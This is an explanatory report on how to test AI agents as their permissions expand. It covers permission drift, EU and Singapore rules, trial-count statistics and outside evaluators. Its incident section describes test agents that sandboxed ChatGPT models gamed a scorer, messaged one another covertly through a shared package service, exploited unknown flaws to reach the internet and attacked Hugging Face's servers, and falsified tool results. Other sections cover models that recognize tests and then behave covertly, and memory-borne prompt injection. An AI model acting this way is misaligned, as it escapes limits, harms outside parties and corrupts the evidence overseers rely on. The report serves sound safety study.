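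Calculating a rate of harm, such as harmful deletions per million deletions, requires counting both the harmful actions and the total actions of the same agents. Anthropic can count the calls that agents make through its API but usually can't see what happened afterwards. People who compile incident catalogs know about the damage, but they don't know how many calls the agents made.

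## Whether test results still hold when permissions change

A test of configuration C shows how often the agent fails with the permissions it had during the test. To rely on that result later, the company has to make three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that it knows what the agent's permissions are, that they stay the same after approval, and that the agent can't get around them.

### How permissions grow after approval

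Suppose the company approves configuration B and then keeps improving it. A new tool, such as a calendar connection, is the easiest expansion to notice because somebody has to decide to add it. Other expansions can happen without anyone deciding on them.

Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company approves a connection to a server, but whoever runs the server can later add tools or change what they do. IMDA advises organizations to let agents use only trusted servers on an approved list. That helps, but it doesn't stop the tools on an approved server from changing.

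Memory can give an agent information that it isn't permitted to look up. If the email agent handles a salary letter for one manager and notes the figure, it may repeat it to a colleague who can't open the letter. A hidden instruction in a message can also stay in memory and take effect days later. Testers who start every trial with an empty memory won't see either problem. In one IMDA case study, the blockchain company Stability Solutions has a public-facing agent that gets its memory from the company's internal agents. They select what information it receives, so its access to data depends on what they do. Employees also screen what outsiders write to it, but the company expects to drop that check as the agent improves.

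Agents can also call other agents as tools. If configuration B isn't permitted to open the company's accounts but can query an accounting agent that is, then in practice B can read the accounts.

Users' settings also affect whether test results hold. IMDA suggests that organizations could let users set their own approval thresholds, in addition to the organization's own limits. Unless those limits are tight, two customers may run the same product with very different degrees of autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code already approve fewer actions by hand than new users do. The company could test configuration B and later find that many customers are running something closer to C.

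A system's test results can go out of date even when the system itself hasn't changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses linked AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now gets inputs unlike those in its own tests, so it may perform worse.

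### When a change requires new tests

The EU's AI Act deals with such changes as "substantial modifications", a term that applies to high-risk systems already on the market. A change counts if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The Act then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, gives a change of operating system as an example. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, as with a changed purpose.

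Adding permissions can be enough to require a new assessment, even if the system's purpose stays the same. CERRE gives the example of new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. It also lists changes to filters and to human oversight among those that could affect compliance. If the email company sold an applicant ranker and removed the step at which a recruiter approves each rejection, it might have to assess the ranker again.

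A new assessment doesn't require repeating every test. CERRE cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, which lets a company skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Giving the email agent permission to send mail wouldn't affect earlier results on the accuracy of its summaries. But the company would have to repeat its prompt injection tests, because a hidden instruction that used to produce a misleading summary could now make the agent send an invoice to a stranger. CERRE considers draft EU guidance on a separate cybersecurity law a useful model. That guidance includes a check for whether an update makes new attacks possible, which would identify most new permissions that warrant concern.

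But the rule covers only systems that are already high-risk, so a plain mail assistant can go from configuration A to C without triggering it. General-purpose agents usually have no conformity assessment, which leaves nothing to compare the changed version with. CERRE adds that such an agent might begin doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do, such as comparing job candidates, and the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't fit this case well.

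Providers also have some control over what counts as unforeseen. CERRE points out that they can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider that lists twenty future tools in it could argue that adding them later is no modification. This is reasonable if the provider tested the agent with those tools, but not if it only listed them. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act closes this loophole by exempting only changes that the provider both determined in advance and assessed. Guidelines on the whole subject were still in preparation in June 2026. (CERRE's paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the guidelines are.)

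Singapore's IMDA recommends, in voluntary guidance that covers every agent, that organizations define in advance what triggers a review. Its suggested triggers include changes in the business around the agent, anomalous behavior, new legal requirements, and technical changes such as a new model or modified tools. The depth of the review depends on the change. A refined prompt might get a light review, while a new model or an adjustment to autonomy might need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require a new risk assessment immediately.

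IMDA's triggers would catch the move from A to C, which the EU's rule misses. But treating prompt changes as minor is risky. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, removing one passage from a request was enough to make an agent overstep. CERRE is more cautious and includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that could matter.

### GovTech's phased rollout

Singapore's GovTech is an example of testing before each expansion. In October 2025 it gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code. According to IMDA, GovTech first tested for common failures and threats, including manipulation of the agents, hallucination and compromised MCP servers, and added controls. It then limited the first phase in three ways.

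| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech's own employees | Developers at other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Tools | The agents' built-in abilities, with no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design program Figma, with others such as GitLab later |
| Systems | No critical infrastructure, and only systems with lower levels of data access | IMDA describes no change |

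Limiting the users to one organization let GovTech train them all. Excluding MCP servers prevented anyone outside GovTech from adding a tool, and the restriction to low-risk systems limited the damage from anything the tests had missed.

During the first phase, GovTech prepared for the second by setting up central logging and monitoring and trying out a way for developers to reach approved servers from inside a sandbox. It had testers attack these safeguards before relying on them. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it in mid-2026. GovTech's own developers get the new server connections before the rest of the government does, so the people with the least experience of the agents don't get the newest permissions first. GovTech chooses further servers according to demand and risk.

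This is close to the rule Sharkey and colleagues proposed, which requires an audit before every expansion of a system's affordances. It also produces evidence that a laboratory test can't, since hundreds of small problems appear only when people do real work. In GovTech's case, these included faulty network settings and too many approval requests.

But IMDA's case study gives no failure rates for the first phase and no standard that the agents had to meet before the second. Between the phases, GovTech also redesigned the sandbox setup because developers found the original too cumbersome. The case study doesn't mention a second round of attacks on the new design. Replacing a safeguard is a good reason to test again, according to IMDA's own advice on managing changes.

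### The agents that got out of their test

GovTech's method assumes that an agent stays within its limits during the early phases. OpenAI made the same assumption about the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in its own sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended this isolation to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. The agents could still install software packages from an internal service they all shared. Most scoring schemes would give that permission very few points.

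METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened, mostly between July 7 and 13. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read themselves, so they left most of it to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but didn't pay them. It set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information.

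Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through the package service, and about 1,200 agents joined the exchange. They got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the service, and on July 10 one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

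METR concluded that the AI agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20, even though an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On July 4, heavy activity by agents brought down the package service, and OpenAI happened to wipe the board when it rebuilt the service. The people in charge of that response didn't know the board existed. They let the tests resume, and the agents had a new board by July 8. IMDA would count anomalous behavior like this as a trigger for review, but that helps only if the people who see the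 behavior tell the people who can stop the test.

### Why a test isn't a low-permission setting

OpenAI's list of permissions was misleading from the start. The agents could send messages without breaking in, using only the minimal permission to install packages, because the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Something similar could happen with a much weaker model. If several copies of the email agent can file mail in a shared folder, each can leave text there that the others will read, even if nobody gave them permission to communicate.

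The limits also failed once the agents attacked them. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated this sandbox" beforehand. Such a test can show that known attacks fail, but these agents used flaws that nobody had known about. The outcome depended on the capabilities the agents could reach, not on the permissions they started with.

OpenAI had also left out the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviews it uses in its products, and its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. It later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards, so this figure comes from OpenAI alone.

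Having many agents made the problem worse. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached separately, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Every agent started with much the same modest permissions, so under ARC's rule that a group gets the tier of its riskiest member, 1,200 cooperating agents would have received a tier no higher than a single agent's.

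Before a test begins, a developer should therefore assess the test environment as it would a deployment, considering how capable the model is, how many copies will run, and which safeguards are off. OpenAI has moved in this direction by building its isolation so that a single breach doesn't by itself give access to the internet. For the most severe alerts, its staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Other developers have reason to do the same. METR says that Anthropic has reported similar escapes, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

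A sealed test mailbox is probably good enough for an email agent built on a modest model. But in the incident, the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and they seemed aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, if a tester gives an agent any route to the log, the agent can alter the evidence used to set its tier. IMDA advises organizations to keep logs that nobody can delete.

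### Realistic tests and safe ones

To find out how configuration C behaves when it can send mail to anyone, testers have to let it send mail. If it can write to real people, the test can do the damage it was meant to prevent, but if testers remove the permission, they are testing something closer to configuration A. IMDA recommends test environments that mirror real ones as closely as possible, but tells organizations to weigh realism against the risk of giving agents access to real tools too early.

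Testers can make a test more realistic by using realistic data, without granting the agent any real permissions. In the trials by Google and Singaporean government agencies, one agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers gave it personal details that the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases the agent included them anyway, sometimes because it treated everything it received as required. The testers could see this in a draft application, without letting the agent submit it.

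Consequences are harder to imitate. A simulated mail server can record where a message would have gone, but it can't easily reproduce an annoyed customer who replies three times or a supplier whose own agent answers within a second. As a compromise, the agent in the Google trials worked with real chatbots, some of which ran in a separate staging environment. For the email agent, the company could create a few hundred accounts, have staff play the correspondents, and block all other addresses. That would test sending and deletion fairly well, though not the effects of a million users.

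### Models that recognize a test

Another drawback of an artificial environment is that the model may notice it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test.

A model may write down only a small part of what it recognizes. Anthropic found this kind of awareness in its Mythos Preview model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. Using probes and a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, it found unexpressed awareness at a rate of 6.5%. A newer translation method found signs of unexpressed awareness 16% of the time. An outside tester who sees only what a model writes would miss the unexpressed cases.

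Apollo Research has evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and measured how often it then acted covertly. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behavior increased. Apollo uses these findings to argue that evaluators like itself need more access, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But the o3 experiment is much better evidence than a correlation because it changed the model's reasoning directly.

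How much test recognition distorts a result depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the email agent misdirects messages in 10 of 1,000 trials and recognizes the test in 65 of them. If it behaved perfectly in those 65 only because it recognized the test, and would otherwise have failed as often as in the other 935, the true rate is about 1.07% instead of 1%. That difference is too small to matter for an ordinary fault such as a misread address. But if the agent were deliberately waiting for a real opportunity, all 65 trials could hide a failure, and the true rate could be as high as 7.5%. Test recognition is therefore a much bigger problem for claims about deception and loss of control than for claims about everyday reliability.

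A restricted environment probably makes it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. For example, a mailbox with twelve messages, no history and a server that rejects every outside address doesn't look real. Good behavior in such an environment is weak evidence about what a capable model would do with full permissions.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and they behaved worse because they were trying to satisfy a scorer. A company therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that behavior in real use will be somewhat worse than in the test.

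Evaluators can reduce the problem if developers let them read a model's full reasoning, examine its internal activity and suppress its awareness of the test. A company that rents a model usually has none of this access. Its best alternative is to do what GovTech did and watch the agent in real use on a small scale, where there is no test for the model to detect.

European law may complicate this for developers. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act allows such testing for high-risk systems, subject to safeguards, but CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models. Developers commonly try out new models on a few selected customers or send a random share of users to the new version. Depending on how regulators read the exemption, a developer that does this could already have to meet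 all the duties that apply to a released model.

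## How much more testing a higher tier should require

Most scoring schemes assign an agent to a tier without specifying how many trials the tier requires. If the trials resemble real use and nobody is attacking the agent, a company can calculate that number from how many requests the agent handles and how often it is allowed to fail.

### From requests to trials

If an agent completes n independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent that fails on a share p of requests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n trials without failing. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can be fairly sure that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, but not that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

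Suppose the company will tolerate an average of one serious failure, such as sending a private file to a stranger, every 100 days. Ten users who each make ten requests a day generate 100 requests daily, and a million users who each make one generate a million.

| | Ten users | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests in 100 days | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Highest tolerable failure rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
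| Clean trials needed | 30,000 | 300 million |

In both cases, the company needs to run three trials for every request the agent handles in 100 days. At ten cents a trial, the tests would cost $3,000 for the small deployment and $30 million for the large one.

A company that wants a good chance of passing needs an agent whose failure rate is well below the limit. An agent with half the allowed failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing the run without a failure, while one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance. The company could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 for the same confidence.

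The large deployment needs 10,000 times as many trials only because the company holds the total number of failures fixed. If the company accepted the same risk per request instead, 30,000 trials would be enough for both deployments, but the large one could have 100 failures a day. That standard seems reasonable for misfiled messages, which users can move back, but much too lax for leaked files.

Permissions also affect how many trials the company needs. If only one request in 1,000 involves permanent deletion, a million requests a day include 1,000 deletions, and the company needs 300,000 clean trials of deletion requests rather than 300 million of all requests. This works only if the agent can't delete anything during the other 999 requests. Since agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, the company would have to enforce that limit outside the model.

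### What an approval step is worth

If the agent makes errors at a rate of p and a human approver misses a share m of them, errors get through at a rate of p × m. An approver who catches 90% of errors therefore cuts the number of trials required tenfold, and one who catches 99% cuts it a hundredfold.

| Share of errors caught | Trials for ten users | Trials for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 300 million |
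| 90% | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 99% | 300 | 3 million |

The company can measure the share by planting errors. If approvers catch all of 300 planted errors, the same formula shows with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. For the large deployment, those 300 planted errors would replace 297 million trials. (The company would then be relying on two estimates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so its overall confidence might be only 90%.)

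That is a large benefit for little effort, but it depends on the approver being as likely to catch the agent's real errors as the planted ones. Approvers who expect planted errors may pay more attention than usual, and real errors may be harder to notice. If a tenth of the agent's serious errors involve fake invoices that would fool anyone, no approver will catch more than 90% of its serious errors.

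Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, worked through a similar problem at NASA, in which three separately written versions of a program vote on every output and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing within an hour, but if they don't, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a good reason to expect failures to coincide. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if different teams wrote them.

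### When clean trials mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company runs 30,000 trials by using 100 sample mailboxes 300 times each. If a fault depends on what is in the mailbox, the repetitions add almost no information. The company effectively has 100 trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below 3%.

Trials must also resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody then knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. An agent tested only on tidy office mail in English could have a very different failure rate for a landlord whose tenants write in four languages. A clean run also counts for little if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it.

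Fixing one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A company that changes its agent every two weeks would rarely finish 300 million trials on any one version, though it could probably reuse results for parts that a change doesn't affect.

If an automatic grader detects only half of the failures, the company needs twice as many trials. A grader that wrongly reports a failure once in 100,000 trials would also produce 3,000 false alarms in 300 million trials, and people would have to check them all.

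The formula doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one email in a billion would make the agent forward a user's invoices. Ordinary mail would almost never trigger the fault, but an attacker who finds the right wording can send that email to every user. A failure rate can't describe this risk, because the number of failures depends on how hard attackers look for the wording and how often they use it. For prompt injection, a higher tier should therefore require testing by attackers who are more skilled and have more time and better access, rather than more random trials.

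### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they wrote their 1993 paper in response to a demand that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. The figure isn't absurd, because at that rate one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of a failure in 30 years.

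In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers with one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because the bugs that remain hardly ever appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

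Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). For that observer, there is an even chance that the system will run for another t₀ without failing.

The result implies that a small pilot gives a company little assurance about a much larger deployment. Suppose configuration C handles 10,000 requests a day for 100 days without a serious failure, which makes a million clean requests. The company then releases it to a million users who each make one request a day. By this reasoning, there is an even chance of a serious failure on the first day and about a 1% chance of getting through 100 days without one. An observer with good reasons to trust the agent would be more optimistic, but those reasons would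 have to come from outside the pilot.

Littlewood and Strigini considered what evidence besides testing could justify more confidence in a system. A good track record helps only a little. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. Combining this with a clean test helps a bit more, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They thought that mathematical proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no case where it had. A mail server's rule that refuses deletion is closer to being a small, well-understood problem than any language model is, which is another reason to rely on permissions to prevent the worst outcomes.

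Agents are easier than aircraft to copy and test in parallel. If a trial takes a minute, 300 million trials would take one copy about 570 years, but 10,000 copies could finish in three weeks. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can establish very low failure rates for a system that gets few inputs and runs quickly in tests, but that checking whether each answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. For an email agent, the time needed to run the trials is therefore less of an obstacle than the work of writing millions of realistic requests and grading the results.

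### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test request by measuring the probability that it would draw out the bad behavior, rather than recording one pass or failure. They did this either by repeating the request or by calculating the probability from the model itself.

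Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they sampled more requests. Let Q(n) be the probability level exceeded by only one request in n. On a graph of −log(−log Q(n)) against log n, the riskiest requests fall roughly on a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in a small sample and extended it.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the line continues, the worst of 100,000 requests will have about a 2% chance. A test with 1,000 requests, run once each, would probably have shown no leak.

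In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked older Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to elicit such instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also tested whether different standing instructions led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such answers were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

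The email company would mostly want to know the chance of at least one failure among all its requests. Forecasts of that chance were less accurate, typically off by a factor of about 20 even with 1,000 test requests. With an error that large, a company expecting one failure in 100 days could see one every five days. The method therefore can't replace 300 million trials without a failure as proof that an agent meets a strict limit, but it can show with far fewer trials that an agent is far from meeting it.

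Forecasting could still save the company a lot of work. The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. At that ratio, the company could use 100,000 requests to forecast the 100 million that its million users make in 100 days. Running each request 100 times would take ten million runs. But the forecasts assume that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

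One way to get the right mix is to use real requests. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that replays earlier conversations, with privacy protections, to a model it hasn't yet released. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI reported that this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognize a test. For coding agents, the method simulates tool calls instead of running them on live systems. The email company could similarly replay mail from users who agree to it, though old mail won't show how people respond to an agent that has just gained permission to write to them.

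### How aviation and medicine grade rigor

Aviation authorities could never test software for long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so they base acceptance on the work that goes into it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, the worst effect of a failure determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet. Some objectives also require a person who didn't do the work to check it.

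| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Between levels C and A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that need an independent check rises sixfold. The tests must also be more thorough. At level C, they must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. For example, a program might send an email if the recipient is known and either the user has approved it or it is an automatic reply. Level A tests would vary each condition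 while holding the other two fixed.

The email company could apply such tests to the ordinary software that enforces its agent's permissions, but not to the model, which has no readable list of decisions to cover. The standard also lets designers put a component at a lower level if they build the aircraft so that the component's failure does less harm, for instance by isolating it from critical systems. This rule carries over to agents more easily, and a company that used it would have good reason to remove permissions before paying for tests.

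DO-178C doesn't let developers replace this work with a predicted failure rate. It gives no guidance on such predictions because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, though it acknowledges that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way. A weakness of DO-178C is that meeting more of its objectives shows how carefully people worked but not how often the software fails.

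Medical device makers use a more flexible method for computer simulations. Under V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the evidence needed to show that a simulation is accurate depends on how much it influences a decision compared with other evidence, and how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. A simulation of whether a heart implant will crack has little influence if engineers also test hundreds of implants on a machine. If the simulation replaces those tests, its influence is high, and the manufacturer needs much better evidence that it is accurate.

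The two questions suit agents well. In configuration B, a person must also approve each message, which reduces the agent's influence but not the consequences of a wrongly sent message. In configuration C, the agent's output alone determines what happens. Under V&V 40, developers also set a separate goal for each part of the evidence, such as the number of physical samples they compare with the simulation. A tier for agents could likewise require many trials but little adversarial effort for an agent that reads only internal mail, and few trials but much adversarial effort for one that answers strangers.

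Regulators have mostly let developers decide how much testing to do. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) find that neither US agency guidance nor the EU's AI Act specifies how much evaluation is enough, because, they argue, detailed rules would soon be out of date. That is a fair reason not to write a number of trials into law, but a regulator could still set the tolerable failure rate and let developers work out how many trials they need.

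### Four levels of assurance

Running more trials doesn't help if the company hides the bad results. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit of a leading AI developer higher the less the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Rough cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
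| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | Sloppy practices and selective reporting of results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

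At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. At level 3, they can examine anything that concerns them, and someone other than the company must pay. Level 4 adds surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and checks on the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

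They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the developers closest to the state of the art. The level therefore depends mainly on how advanced the developer is, not on what any one agent is permitted to do. Configuration C wouldn't get its own audit, and few email companies could afford one. But for smaller products too, the company's own claims should count for less as the stakes rise.

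Independence is difficult for auditors in such a small field. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees raises doubts about the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors can stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Many experts also hold shares in those developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

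### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators usually worked under tight restrictions until late 2026, when two companies began trying out closer access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning and test a version with fewer safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

Outsiders also tended to arrive when the model was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo again has a stake in the conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

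On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that it can't veto publication.

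A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not work because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less if the aim is to publish facts that outsiders couldn't otherwise get, though METR couldn't do that either if it lost access.

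OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms of access are narrower than Altman promised.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes some of the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

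METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

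In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

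OpenAI's arrangements are as short as those at assurance levels 1 and 2, and they provide some of the internal access of level 2. They fall far short of level 3, at which auditors could examine any area of concern without asking. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because a model can do serious harm before its release. Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more freedom, but it too depends on the company's continued consent.

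## Which thresholds should trigger stricter evaluation

A higher tier may require thousands of times as many trials as a lower one, so it matters when an agent moves up. Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before any expansion of a system's affordances. They also say a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may change its abilities enough to warrant another audit. A company that adjusts its agent every week can't follow that rule in full, so it needs a few conditions that are easy to recognize and usually mean a jump in risk.

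The table compares seven candidate thresholds, some of which were proposed for purposes other than testing. Meta's condition calls for supervision, for example, and ARC's scores lead mainly to safeguards, but a company could use either to trigger tests as well.

| Trigger | Who proposes it | Can an outsider verify it? | What it misses | What it catches needlessly | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
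| First write access to shared data | ARC, roughly | Yes, from the account's rights | Leaks and bad advice from read-only agents | Small edits that are easy to fix | Have another agent make the changes |
| First irreversible action | ARC, Narayanan and Nagaraj | Mostly, by trying to undo it | Damage from many small reversible actions | Routine messages | Call an action reversible because a backup exists |
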